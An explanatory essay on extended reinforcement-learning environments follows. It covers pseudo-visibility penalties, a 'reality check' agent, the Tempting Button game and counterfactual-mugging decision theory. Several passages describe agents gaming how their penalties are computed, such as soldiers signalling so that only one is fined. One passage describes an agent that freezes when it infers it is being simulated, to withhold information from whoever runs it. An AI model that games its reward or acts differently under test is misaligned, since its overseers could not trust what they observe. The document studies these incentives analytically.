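To a player, the guard would seem oblivious until the last moment. The designer can move that moment by changing q. At a fine of 50, the guard waits until the player is opening the chest, and at any fine above 100 it never reacts. The threshold also depends on how often reacting prevents a theft. If reacting prevented only half the thefts, it would save 50p on average, and the guard would react only if p were above 0.4.

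If the player were truly invisible, the guard would receive only D(S), so it would have to do the same thing whether the player was across the courtyard or opening the chest, however much it stood to lose. The guard still sees a pseudo-visible player, so it can tell when the fine is worth incurring. Raising q makes pseudo-visibility more like invisibility, because fewer situations justify the fine.

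The fine applies to each action separately, so a reaction that takes three steps could be fined 60 in total, but it may be fined less. Suppose the guard leaves its post when it sees the player beside the chest, and is fined 20. In the next scene, the guard is already away from its post, and erasing the player doesn't put it back. If its policy is to run to the chest whenever it is away from its post, it would do so with the player erased too, so it isn't fined again.

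A character can also avoid the fine by changing what it does when the player is absent. Suppose the player gets close to the chest once every 200 steps, and reacting reduces the guard's reward by an average of 0.1 per step. If standing over the chest all the time would reduce its reward by less than that, the guard would do better to stand there. It would then act the same with and without the player in view, so it would never be fined. Alexander and Pedersen give the example of a street racer that swerves all over the road at all times, which may let it cut off a pseudo-visible player without having reacted to anyone. How much the racer swerves depends on the size of the fine and on how much reward it loses by hitting a lamp-post.

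With several characters, one can incur the penalty on behalf of the rest. Alexander and Pedersen suggest that a group of soldiers might develop a signalling system in which one soldier points at the pseudo-visible player and the others open fire. The pointing soldier incurs the penalty q because it is reacting to the player. The others are reacting to the pointing, which they would still see if the environment erased the player from their view, so they would fire either way and incur no penalty. If five soldiers each reacted to the player for one step with q = 20, their penalties would total 100. With a signal, the total is 20, though the others have to wait a step for it. This could not happen with a truly invisible player, because no soldier would know where to point.

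A player could also exploit the rule by dressing up as a pseudo-visible player. In training, the environment reads the player's status from the game's internal state, but a character sees only the player's appearance. The character may therefore keep ignoring a disguised player it could have attacked without penalty.

### Showing the agent its own hypothetical action

All of these examples describe what a character has an incentive to do, but it may not learn to do it. When the guard acts in the scene it sees, it sometimes loses 20 points, depending on what it would have done in a scene it doesn't see. Its policy for that other scene may also change during training, so an action that lost no points earlier can lose 20 later. Alexander and Pedersen know of no leading agent designed to consider what it would have done had the player been invisible, and they suspect that leading agents would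 have trouble with the fines.

Their remedy is to work out the answer and attach it to the scene. For any agent A, they define a modified agent, SelfRefl(A), that does the following whenever it receives a scene:

1. It checks whether the scene contains a pseudo-visible player. If there is none, it adds the label −1, which is not a valid action, and skips to step 4.
2. It erases the player from the scene, gives the erased scene the label −1, and asks A what it would do.
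3. It labels the original scene with A's answer.
4. It passes the labelled scene to A and takes the action A chooses.

It also labels the scenes that A trains on. If the guard would patrol left with the player out of view, A receives a picture of the player beside the chest, labelled "patrol left". The environment will compare A's action with this same label, because SelfRefl(A) adds the same −1 when the environment queries it on the erased scene, and so gives the same answer. To predict the fine, A only has to learn that it loses q when it departs from the label, though it still has to decide when departing is worthwhile.

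The modification requires two additional tools, one for recognizing a pseudo-visible player in a scene and one for erasing the player. Erasing the player might be difficult for an agent that sees only the finished picture, since it has to recover whatever was behind the player. The training environment doesn't have to recover anything, because it drew the scene before adding the player.

Either the agent or the environment can add the labels, with the same result. Alexander and Pedersen prove that an ordinary agent A in an environment that supplies the labels takes the same actions and receives the same rewards as SelfRefl(A) in the original pseudo-visibility environment. At each step, A receives the same labelled scene after the same training in both cases, so it chooses the same action, which leads to the same reward and the same next scene. They note that labelling by the environment may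 be easier to build with current technology, but they consider SelfRefl(A) more natural because they see the shortcoming as the agent's.

Alexander and Pedersen argue informally that labels improve performance, which the equivalence doesn't show. Their argument begins with a different environment, in which the label in each scene with a pseudo-visible player is an action picked at random, and the agent receives a penalty of q whenever it takes any other action. This is an ordinary learning problem, because the penalty depends only on what the agent can see and what it does. They show that if the underlying game is a Markov decision process (one in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action), then so is the game with random labels. An agent that is good at such problems should therefore learn to take the labels into account.

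The environment with real labels is the same except that the labels come from the agent's own policy. Alexander and Pedersen argue that this should, if anything, make the environment easier to learn. If A found no pattern in the labels, they would look random to it, and A already does well when the labels are random. By the equivalence, SelfRefl(A) would then do just as well in the original environment.

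This is a reasonable argument, but random labels have the advantage of varying, so the agent soon learns that the fine depends on the label. The real label may be "patrol left" for thousands of steps, and the guard could conclude that patrolling left always avoids the fine. If its policy for the erased scene later changed to "patrol right", it would have to learn the rule again. Training also changes the agent's policy and therefore the real labels, but not the random ones.

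Alexander and Pedersen do not claim a theorem, and say they don't know how to state formally that SelfRefl(A) performs better than A, partly because some agents may already reflect on their own behavior and have nothing to gain from the labels. They also report no experiments, so the oblivious guard, the swerving racer and the signalling soldiers are predictions about what training would produce. They concede that such game rules might be somewhat impractical because they are complex.

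### When the agent's own intention is a clue

Causal reinforcement learning, which studies how agents can use cause and effect to make decisions, also has policies that take one of the agent's own actions as an input. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino with two slot machines. Two things determine which machine a gambler is inclined to play: whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other, and the gamblers don't realize that either affects them. The casino does, and sets the chances of winning accordingly:

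| Gambler | Blinking | Natural choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | No | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Yes | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | No | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Yes | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, and those who choose by coin toss win 30%, whichever machine they land on. A gambler who notices the inclination and plays the other machine wins 45% of the time. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define such a policy as a rule that takes the intended action and returns the action to perform. The intention comes before the rule is applied, so the definition isn't circular, though they acknowledge that it looks self-referential. They also prove that the best such policy is never worse than the best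 one that disregards the intention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a learner that disregards it here can't do better than 30%, so its shortfall from the best policy grows in proportion to the number of plays. In simulations of 1,000 plays, Bareinboim and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm fell about 150 wins short of always choosing the better machine, while a version that used both the intention and data on ordinary gamblers fell about 1 short. The intention is useful because it has the same hidden causes as the payout. The machines never simulate the gambler, and each machine's chance of paying out in a given row of the table would stay the same if the gambler's inclinations changed. The guard's fine has no such hidden cause. If the guard changed what it would do with the player erased, the same action in the same scene could go from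 a fine of 20 to no fine.

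## An agent that freezes in histories it could not have produced

An agent can raise its rewards in an extended environment by changing what it would do in histories that never happen, while responding to every real history as before. Alexander and colleagues propose one such change, the **reality check**, which works on any agent. The modified agent looks through its history for an action it would not have taken. If it finds none, it does what the original agent would do. If it finds one, it freezes, repeating its first action forever.

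If π is the original agent, its reality check is

π_RC(x₁y₁ … xₙ) = π(x₁y₁ … xₙ) if the history is possible for π_RC, and π(x₁) otherwise

The definition mentions π_RC on both sides but isn't circular. Whether a history is possible depends only on what the agent does in shorter histories, so we can define π_RC on the shortest histories first and then on longer ones. For example, if an agent's first action is a, then every history that starts with a different action b is impossible for it, and its reality check takes action a in all of them.

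Alexander and colleagues compare the modified agent to someone who suspects they are dreaming and asks how they got there. In their October 2021 preprint, they also describe the agent as concluding that it must be a simulation and freezing to avoid giving information to whoever is running it.

In an extended environment, we can ask what an agent would do after an action it would never take, because a history is only an input to the policy, and the policy returns an action for it even if no run could contain it. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* discusses a similar difficulty in decision theory, where a perfect predictor never gives a lift to an agent that would defect afterwards. Supposing that such an agent got a lift contradicts the setup, and anything follows from a contradiction. The question makes sense again if the predictor makes a mistake once in 10,000 times, but extended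 environments don't need the mistake.

### Why the real agent never freezes

A history is possible for π_RC exactly when it is possible for π. As long as π_RC would have taken every action so far, it acts as π does, so both would take the same next action. If a history contains an action that one of them would not have taken, the first such action is therefore the same for both. A second reality check has no further effect, because it would detect the same impossible histories and respond with the same action.

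The real agent chose every action in its own history, so its history is always one it could have produced, and it never freezes. This argument doesn't depend on the environment, so it also holds in extended environments.

π and π_RC act alike in every history that is possible for them, so they are traditionally equivalent and have identical runs in any ordinary environment. An extended environment can also base rewards on what each agent would do in impossible histories, so it can reward the two differently. Their actions may then differ, but only because they have received different percepts.

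These proofs assume that the history records the actions the agent chose. If a robot chose action a but its motor slipped and the history recorded action b, the reality check would freeze the real robot permanently. The same would happen to an agent that trained on another player's recorded moves, unless it would have made all of them itself.

Alexander and colleagues wrote the reality check as a function that takes an agent class and returns a new one. Each new agent stores an instance of the original and uses it to choose actions. Before training on a step, the new agent compares the action in the training data with the action it would take itself, so it does not need to reread its history. If the two match, it trains the stored agent on that step. Otherwise, it ignores all further training and repeats its first action. An environment that simulates the new agent therefore runs a simulation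 within a simulation.

The comparison only works if the agent gives the same answer each time it is given the same history. An agent that tossed a fresh coin every time would fail the check half the time, so the real agent would almost certainly freeze within ten steps. An agent that reads its coin tosses from a fixed list doesn't have this problem. Alexander and colleagues note that if the original class is semi-deterministic, the new class is too.

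They also considered a simpler version that freezes on an action chosen in advance. They preferred freezing on the agent's first action because it avoids an arbitrary choice and because the available actions differ between environments.

### What changes when rewards are zeroed

In the zeroed-reward environment, an agent's first −1 makes the altered history one it could not have produced. If the agent has a reality check, its copy does too, so from the next step onward the copy freezes, repeating its first action. That action is the same as the agent's first action, because the opening reward is already 0. From then on, the environment gives +1 for the agent's first action and −1 for anything else.

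The win-stay agent, which repeats its last action after a reward of +1 and otherwise switches, earned an average of 0 per step without the reality check. The next trace is again a derivation by hand, not an experimental result:

| Step | Last reward | Real action | Action with rewards zeroed | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | a | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | a | b | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | b | a (frozen) | −1 |
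| 4 | −1 | a | a (frozen) | +1 |
| 5 | +1 | a | a (frozen) | +1 |

At step 2 the agent repeats a, although it would have switched to b after a reward of 0. The altered history at step 3 contains this second a, so the copy freezes on a. The agent, which has just switched to b, loses another point. It then switches back to a and keeps repeating it, earning +1 each time.

The reality check lowers the agent's reward at step 3 from +1 to −1, and its total reward is higher than the unmodified agent's only from step 6 onward. If later rewards count for much less, the later gains don't make up for the loss at step 3. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the weighted total falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

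Alexander and colleagues make the general argument with a deterministic Q-learner. Its actions depend on its past rewards, so at some step it will almost certainly do something it would not have done if those rewards had been 0. The environment then rewards one fixed action, and a Q-learner thrives in an environment that simple. But the reality check only improves the agent's score if the environment was harder before. Here are the rewards for seven of the agents from earlier sections, also worked out by hand:

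| Agent | Without the reality check | With the reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | always +1 | always +1 |
| Lose-switch | always +1 | always +1 |
| Win-stay | +1, −1, +1, −1, … | +1, −1, −1, then always +1 |
| Reactive (switches after any nonzero reward) | +1, then always −1 | +1, −1, +1, −1, … |
| Q-learner that tries b first | +1, −1, then always +1 | +1, −1, −1, then always +1 |
| Does a until a reward isn't +1, then b forever | +1, −1, then always +1 | +1, then always −1 |
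| Alternates for ten steps, then does a forever if all ten rewards were +1 | +1 for 11 steps, then always −1 | −1 at step 12, otherwise always +1 |

The Q-learner loses two points because its unmodified copy was already taking action a at every step from the second on. The reality check changes the target from a to b, so the agent has to learn to take b instead. It would lose more if it also kept exploring. If it picked one of the two actions at random on 10% of its steps, it would take the wrong action on at least 5% of all steps, because the frozen copy doesn't explore, and its average reward would be at most 0.9.

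The agent that gives up on *a* after a disappointing reward does very badly under the reality check. It switches permanently to *b* at the same step that its copy freezes on *a*, so their actions never match again. The reactive agent benefits from a fixed target but can't stay on it, because each +1 makes it switch away.

### Where the reality check makes no difference

The reality check can affect an agent's rewards only if the environment evaluates the agent's policy on an impossible history. If the environment evaluates policies only on possible histories, π_RC and π give the same outputs, so the two agents have identical runs.

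The separate all-zero world, one of the other readings of "ignoring rewards", is an environment like this. The copy there chooses every action in its own history, so it never freezes. For example, the win-stay agent's copy still does a, b, a, b, and so on, so the agent still earns +1 once and then −1 forever. The reality check that rescued the agent under the main rule doesn't help it here.

The guard in the pseudo-visibility game gets no help either. The environment erases the player only from the current scene, and the guard chose all its earlier actions itself, so it could have produced the altered history.

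By contrast, with the reality check, zeroing all rewards has the same effect as zeroing only the positive ones. Both rules give an agent the same rewards up to and including its first −1. After that, both altered histories are impossible, and the copy repeats the same first action under either rule.

The halved learning rate is slightly different because the copy trains on the agent's real history. That history is always possible for the agent, but it becomes impossible for the copy when the agent does something the copy would not have done, and the copy then freezes.

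The reality check can make a constant target vary. In the reversed-history environment, the unmodified win-stay agent's target is always b, so the agent earns +1 at every step after the second. Under the win-stay rule, two neighbouring actions are the same if the reward between them is +1, and different otherwise. This also holds when the history is read backwards, so only the first action in the reversed history can make that history impossible. That action is the agent's latest real one. If it is a, the history is possible and the target is still b. If it is b, the history is impossible because the agent never opens with b, so the copy freezes on a and the target becomes a.

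The target is therefore always the opposite of the agent's last action, so the agent earns +1 when it switches and −1 when it repeats. Since it repeats after every +1 and switches after every −1, its rewards alternate and average 0. Alexander and colleagues list reversed history among the environments where they expect the reality check to help, but they predict this only for intelligent agents, and the win-stay agent is hardly intelligent.

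### The 2021 test in 25 environments

In the October 2021 preprint, Alexander and colleagues conjectured that the reality check improves most agents designed for ordinary environments, on a suitably weighted average over all extended environments. They tested it on their library of 25 environments and the 25 opposites, replacing the reversed-history and déjà vu environments, which were too slow to include.

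Each agent ran for 100,000 steps in every environment and every opposite. Alexander and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds and averaged the results, giving each environment the same weight. Each reward was −1, 0 or +1.

| Agent | Original score | Score with reality check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.5395 ± 0.0030 | 0.5720 ± 0.0038 | +0.0325 |
| DQN | 0.5174 ± 0.0068 | 0.6072 ± 0.0057 | +0.0898 |
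| A2C | 0.6145 ± 0.0061 | 0.6368 ± 0.0045 | +0.0223 |
| PPO | 0.0696 ± 0.0005 | 0.3332 ± 0.0019 | +0.2636 |
| Simple | 0.7567 ± 0.0000 | 0.7146 ± 0.0031 | −0.0421 |

The ± figures are standard errors. A random agent and a constant agent both scored 0, with and without the reality check.

All four learning agents improved. A2C's gain is the least certain, at about three times its standard error if we treat the two measurements as independent. The other gains are much larger than chance variation between seeds would explain. But the standard errors don't account for the choice of environments, which Alexander and colleagues selected because they were theoretically interesting. The gains can't have come from environments that evaluate only possible histories, so the agents must have exceeded their average gains in some of the others.

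The simple agent takes the first action that has never led to a punishment for the current observation, or a default action if there isn't one. It had the highest score of all, which Alexander and colleagues attribute to their environments being unsophisticated. They say it failed to improve because an agent that can't learn much has no use for a more predictable environment. That would explain an unchanged score, but its score fell by more than 13 standard errors. One possible reason is that freezing sometimes disturbs a target that the agent was already matching, as it does for the win-stay agent in reversed history.

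Alexander and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank the learning agents. A2C, for instance, is a family of agents with many possible settings, and they tested only one version. The three neural-network agents used mostly default settings from a standard software library. The whole test ran on a consumer laptop without a graphics processor, so the results are evidence about small agents learning from scratch in 2021.

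### Balancing a pole with two joysticks

Very simple agents can do well in very simple environments by luck, so Alexander and colleagues combined two of their environments with CartPole for the 2022 version of the paper. CartPole is a standard test in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright.

They suggest picturing a game with two joysticks that differ only in colour. Either joystick can move the cart in either direction, so each action is a pair, a movement and a joystick. In the zeroed-reward version, the agent is penalized if it uses a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its rewards had been 0. In the other version, the agent is compared with a copy that has half its learning rate.

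If r is the reward from the game, the agent receives

r if the joysticks match, and min(r − 1, −1) otherwise

A mismatch therefore lowers the agent's reward by at least 1, to −1 or less. A game reward of 5 becomes −1, and a game reward of −3 becomes −4. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, so a mismatch turns +1 into −1.

The reality check applies to the whole pair, so the copy freezes as soon as the history contains a movement it would not have made, even if the joysticks have always matched. It then repeats its first pair. Because the penalty depends only on the joystick, the agent can avoid every later penalty by using the joystick it started with, while still moving the cart in any way.

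Alexander and colleagues ran DQN and PPO with and without the reality check for 10,000 episodes in each combined environment, and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. They report that the reality check significantly improved both agents in both environments. They graph the average reward per episode but don't state the scores, so the size of the improvement is harder to judge than in the 2021 test.

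It is also unclear whether the agents got better at balancing the pole or at matching the joysticks. CartPole gives a reward of 1 even on the step when the pole falls. In the program printed in the paper, the game then restarts, and the agent's only signal is a sudden change in its observation. Its reward at each step is therefore +1 if the joysticks match and −1 otherwise, whether or not it is balancing the pole. The total for an episode depends on both how long the pole stays up and how often the joysticks match, so an improvement in either could raise it.

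### Whether the check is self-reflection

Alexander and colleagues argue that the reality check is inherently self-reflective. To verify its history, the agent has to determine what it would have done in its earlier position. An ordinary Q-learner uses its estimates to choose actions, but never compares its past actions with its own policy.

The objection is that this comparison never affects what the agent actually does, because the real history always passes the check. The agent learns and acts exactly as the original would after the same percepts, and any improvement comes from making its hypothetical behaviour trivial.

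The last agent in the table of seven, for example, alternates for ten steps and then takes action a forever, with or without the reality check. Yet the reality check changes its reward from −1 to +1 at every step after the twelfth. The agent hasn't learned anything about itself, and by then its actions no longer depend on its rewards. It scores well because its copy happens to freeze on the action the agent had already settled on. If the agent had settled on b, it would have earned −1 forever.

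Suppose an agent with two actions checked its history in the same way, but tossed a coin when it found a history it could not have produced. In the zeroed-reward environment, its copy would become unpredictable after the first mismatch, and the agent would average about 0 per step from then on. Both agents do the same amount of self-examination, so the difference in their scores comes from the freezing.

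Alexander and colleagues largely agree about the mechanism. They attribute the improvement to the agent's behaviour becoming trivial in impossible histories, which makes the environment more predictable. The disagreement is over whether to call the result self-reflection, and their wording became more cautious over time. The abstract of the 2021 preprint describes the reality check as a transformation that "experimentally seems to increase self-reflection". The journal version's abstract states instead that it seems to increase some standard agents' performance in a certain type of extended environment.

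### Environments that punish freezing

The preprint acknowledges that an environment could deliberately penalize an agent whose simulations appear to freeze in impossible histories. For example, it could evaluate the policy on a hundred varied histories, all beginning with a first action the agent would never have taken. The reward would be −1 if the policy returned the agent's usual first action every time, and +1 otherwise. An agent with a reality check would earn −1 at every step, whatever real actions it took.

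Alexander and colleagues reply that such environments are highly contrived. They conjecture that environments where the reality check does harm are, on average, more contrived than those where it helps, and so deserve less weight in a fair average. In the 2022 paper they add that they know of no natural-seeming environment where it would generally do harm. They concede that the overall result depends on how the weights are chosen, and that nobody knows exactly what makes a choice of weights natural.

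The reply works against an environment designed to detect and punish freezing, but it is less convincing against one that simulates impossible histories for an ordinary reason. Suppose a tester wants to know how a self-driving car would recover from steering into the wrong lane, which its policy never does. The environment simulates the car just after that mistake and rewards it for steering back. This is a sensible test, and it isn't aimed at freezing. But the history is impossible for the car, so a car with a reality check would repeat its first action. If it had begun the run by accelerating, it would accelerate in the wrong lane.

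## Giving up a sure reward because other rewards depend on giving it up

An agent that ignores its rewards in the zeroed-reward environment gives up nothing. In Tempting Button, another environment from the same library, the agent does best by turning down every available reward of +1.

Alexander and colleagues describe an agent that wanders from room to room, one per turn. Each room has a 25% chance of containing a button. If there is a button, the agent earns +1 for pushing it and −1 for doing anything else. If there is no button, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment determines what the agent would have done had there been a button, and the agent earns −1 if it would have pushed it and +1 if it would not.

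The counterfactual history differs from the real one only in its last observation, which now shows a button. The agent chose every action in that history, so a reality check would change nothing. (Newcomb's problem also needs only a change in the latest observation.)

The best policy is never to push the button, even though an agent that sees it earns 2 more by pushing it than by leaving it, and past pushes don't affect later rewards.

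### The arithmetic

Suppose an agent pushes with probability p whenever it sees a button. In a room with a button, it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. In a room without one, it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Its average reward per turn is therefore

0.25(2p − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p

An agent that tosses a coin at each button averages 0. In 100 rooms with the expected number of buttons, the two extreme policies earn:

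| Policy | 25 rooms with a button | 75 rooms without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always push | +25 | −75 | −50 |
| Never push | −25 | +75 | +50 |

If buttons appear with frequency f instead of 25%, the average becomes (1 − 2f)(1 − 2p). When f is below 50%, the first factor is positive and never pushing is best. When f is above 50%, always pushing is best. At exactly 50%, every policy averages 0.

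Randomness does less harm here than under the zeroed-reward rule because each reward depends on only one answer, either the agent's or its copy's, so the two answers don't have to match.

### What four learning agents did

The table gives the four learning agents' scores in Tempting Button from the 100,000-step test of 2021. The last column was calculated by solving 0.5 − p for p, not measured.

| Agent | Average reward per turn | Implied share of buttons pushed |
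|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four agents did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The standard errors are all below 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the differences between the agents. The Q-learner's 95% is what we would expect from an agent that had settled on pushing but still picked one of two actions at random on a tenth of its steps.

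Alexander and colleagues don't explain why PPO did better than the others. According to the formula, it must have pushed fewer buttons. PPO also had the lowest average of the four across the library, so it may have learned less in 100,000 steps, which would help in a game where learning to push buttons, the obvious lesson, lowers the score.

### Why the agents learn to push

These agents train on individual steps. In this game, pushing a button always gives a reward of +1 on that step, and leaving one always gives −1. Neither choice changes the chance that the next room has a button. The penalties for being an agent that pushes buttons all come in rooms without buttons, where the agent took some other action.

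The next table shows the expected total reward, with a discount of 0.9 per turn, if the agent takes the action once and then returns to its usual policy.

| Action now | Agent that always pushes | Agent that never pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Push the button | −3.5 | 5.5 |
| Leave the button | −5.5 | 3.5 |
| Anything, in a room without a button | −5.5 | 5.5 |

Pushing is worth 2 more than leaving in both columns. But every entry for the agent that never pushes is at least 9 higher than the one beside it. A Q-learner compares actions within a column. Even if it started out leaving every button, it would begin to push as soon as it explored and found that pushing earns more. Its rewards in rooms without buttons would then fall from +1 to −1 for every action, so nothing in its table would connect the loss with pushing.

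A2C and PPO adjust their action probabilities directly, but this doesn't solve the problem. Raising p from 0 to 1 increases the average reward by 0.5 because of the rooms with buttons and reduces it by 1.5 because of the rooms without them. These agents also credit each reward to the actions they actually took, so their updates account for the gain of 0.5 but not the loss of 1.5.

An agent could discover the loss by comparing whole policies. It could push every button for 1,000 turns, leave every button alone for another 1,000, and compare its average rewards, which would be about −0.5 and +0.5, give or take 0.03. This schedule would have to be part of the agent's policy, so that a copy with the same history would be at the same point in the schedule. Alexander and colleagues suggest that an agent has no apparent way of discovering the dependence unless it asks itself what it would do if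 there were a button. An agent that compared averages could discover which policy earns more without asking that question, though it wouldn't know why.

Hiding the buttons from the agent would also help. If a Q-learner received the same observation in every room, it would act the same way whether or not there was a button, so the copy's answer would always match the Q-learner's real action. Pushing would then earn −0.5 on average and not pushing +0.5, and the Q-learner could learn this in the ordinary way. It does worse when it can see the buttons because it can then treat the rooms that have them as a separate case.

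### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar choice that you face only once. Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and can predict what people would do, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

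Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else in the world will change if you pay. You also couldn't have signed a contract in advance, since you first heard of the game after the toss.

| Policy | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

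Paying can have the higher average payoff even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Because the prize is 100 times the payment, the probability that Omega predicts payment only has to be more than one percentage point higher for someone who would pay than for someone who wouldn't.

The button game has the same form. In both games, a policy gives something up in one case to gain something in another, and it is worth adopting in advance if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. Leaving a button loses 2 in 25% of rooms and gains 2 in the other 75%. Paying Omega costs $100 half the time and gains $10,000 the other half. With these amounts, paying would have the higher average unless the chance of tails were above about 99%.

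### The case for paying

Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best before it sees any evidence, and then follows it. Wei Dai first set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), using the mugging as an example. Dai writes the game as a short program that calls the agent's decision procedure twice, once when Omega asks for the money and once inside Omega's prediction. If the procedure returns "give $100", it does so in both places. An agent that considers the whole program therefore counts the $10,000 as well as the $100.

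McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a later version of the theory. The agent scores every possible rule f for turning inputs into actions:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

Here E is a way events could turn out, U(E) is how much the agent values E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows rule f. The agent finds the rule with the highest score and applies it to whatever input it receives. The rule can give different responses to different inputs, but the agent doesn't recalculate the scores when it learns that the coin landed tails. The heads case therefore keeps its weight of one half, and the agent pays.

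Functional decision theory leads to a similar answer. Yudkowsky and Soares (*Functional Decision Theory*, 2017) argue that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or accurately predicts that procedure. In the version they prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy. They defend the theory with other examples, but three of their arguments also apply to the mugging.

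One argument for paying Omega concerns commitments made in advance. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory evaluates it by what it would be evidence for. Followers of either of these two standard theories refuse to pay once Omega asks, although the LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that they would see the value of agreeing beforehand. Nesov imagines a contract under which you would lose $1,000 if you failed to pay Omega. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself like this, it is also rational to act as though you had. Doing so saves the trouble of arranging a contract and works even when nobody warned you.

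They also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. In the mugging, someone who decides after seeing the coin does expect to be worse off for seeing it. If they had to choose before the coin landed, they would agree to pay and expect to gain $4,950. If they see the coin first, they refuse to pay on tails, so their expected gain is zero. The Q-learner that did better when its observations were hidden has the same problem.

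Their third argument, which they consider the most important, is that agents who follow their theory end up with more on average. A commenter on Nesov's post illustrates this with a different ending, in which Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000 but predicted that you would have refused to pay $100. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and before the toss this ending is as likely as the other one.

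Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that they say is equivalent to the mugging but needs only a shrewd opponent, so the problem may matter even though nobody meets Omega. Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs make it best for him to state what he really believes.

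If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she would lose $1 whenever she drew a high card. Her average loss would be 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. Hiding a low card therefore costs her 25 cents, but being someone who hides low cards saves her 75 cents when the card is high.

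### The case for refusing

The argument for refusing is that you already know the coin landed tails, so you have no chance of receiving the $10,000, and paying would leave you $100 poorer. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that causal and evidential decision theory both support refusing. Paying can't cause Omega to have given you the prize, and once you know the coin landed tails, paying isn't evidence that you will get it either.

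In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection using blackmail. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Functional decision theory advises you to refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. In the same way, someone facing Omega after tails can't choose to be in the heads case.

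Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. They discuss a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage and who targets only people she expects to pay. If she mistook a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing would cost $900 on average and paying would cost $1,000. They say the agent should refuse even after receiving the blackmail letter, when refusing means losing $1,000,000. They would advise paying if her error rate were above 0.1%, since refusing would then cost more on average.

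Schwarz also questions the claim that such agents do better. Among agents who have already received the letter, those who pay do far better. Those who refuse do better only if we also count the letters that each kind of agent never receives. Schwarz agrees that this comparison makes sense for an engineer choosing what kind of agent to build, but he doesn't think it shows that refusing is rational for the person holding the letter.

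Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent using a good theory of choice should endorse using it. An agent using causal decision theory would instead change itself, if it could, to handle future problems of this kind differently. They acknowledge that some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that making a plan and later abandoning it can both be rational. Schwarz says of the blackmail case that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts, and this seems true of the mugging too. Both sides can agree that an engineer should build an agent that pays Omega. They disagree about whether it follows that the agent should pay once it knows how the coin landed.

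An agent can also make the sacrifice without a new theory of choice. Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants. Someone too proud to give in to a blackmailer will refuse on ordinary causal grounds, and will seldom get blackmailed. Someone who disliked backing out of bargains they would have agreed to might likewise pay Omega. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating such choices as something like cooperation with your past self, and argues that this gives the same recommendations and is much less counterintuitive.

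### Might you be the prediction?

A causal decision theorist might also pay because they are unsure who is being asked. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of you through the tails conversation. If Omega asks you for $100, you can't tell whether you are the original after tails or the copy after heads. If you are the copy, paying causes the original to receive $10,000. If you think the two cases are equally likely and you care about the original's money, paying is worth $4,950 on average, the same as before the toss.

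The same reasoning applies to the button. The environment shows the copy a button in the 75% of rooms that don't have one, so an agent that sees a button has a 75% chance of being the copy. Pushing the button raises the original's reward by 2 if the agent is the original and lowers it by 2 if the agent is the copy, for an average loss of 1.

This only works if Omega runs a copy of the agent that can't tell itself from the original. Omega might instead make its prediction without running one. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) also finds that the approach can fail even with copies. In one of its examples, an agent that gives any weight to being the original prefers to take a box, although the best policy, judged in advance, is to take none. If the agent can't randomize, none of the beliefs the paper considers would lead it to follow that policy.

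### Which possibilities count in advance

An agent that chooses a policy in advance can choose a bad one if it leaves out some possibilities. Another commenter on Nesov's post imagines a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so refusing is better if q is above about 33%.

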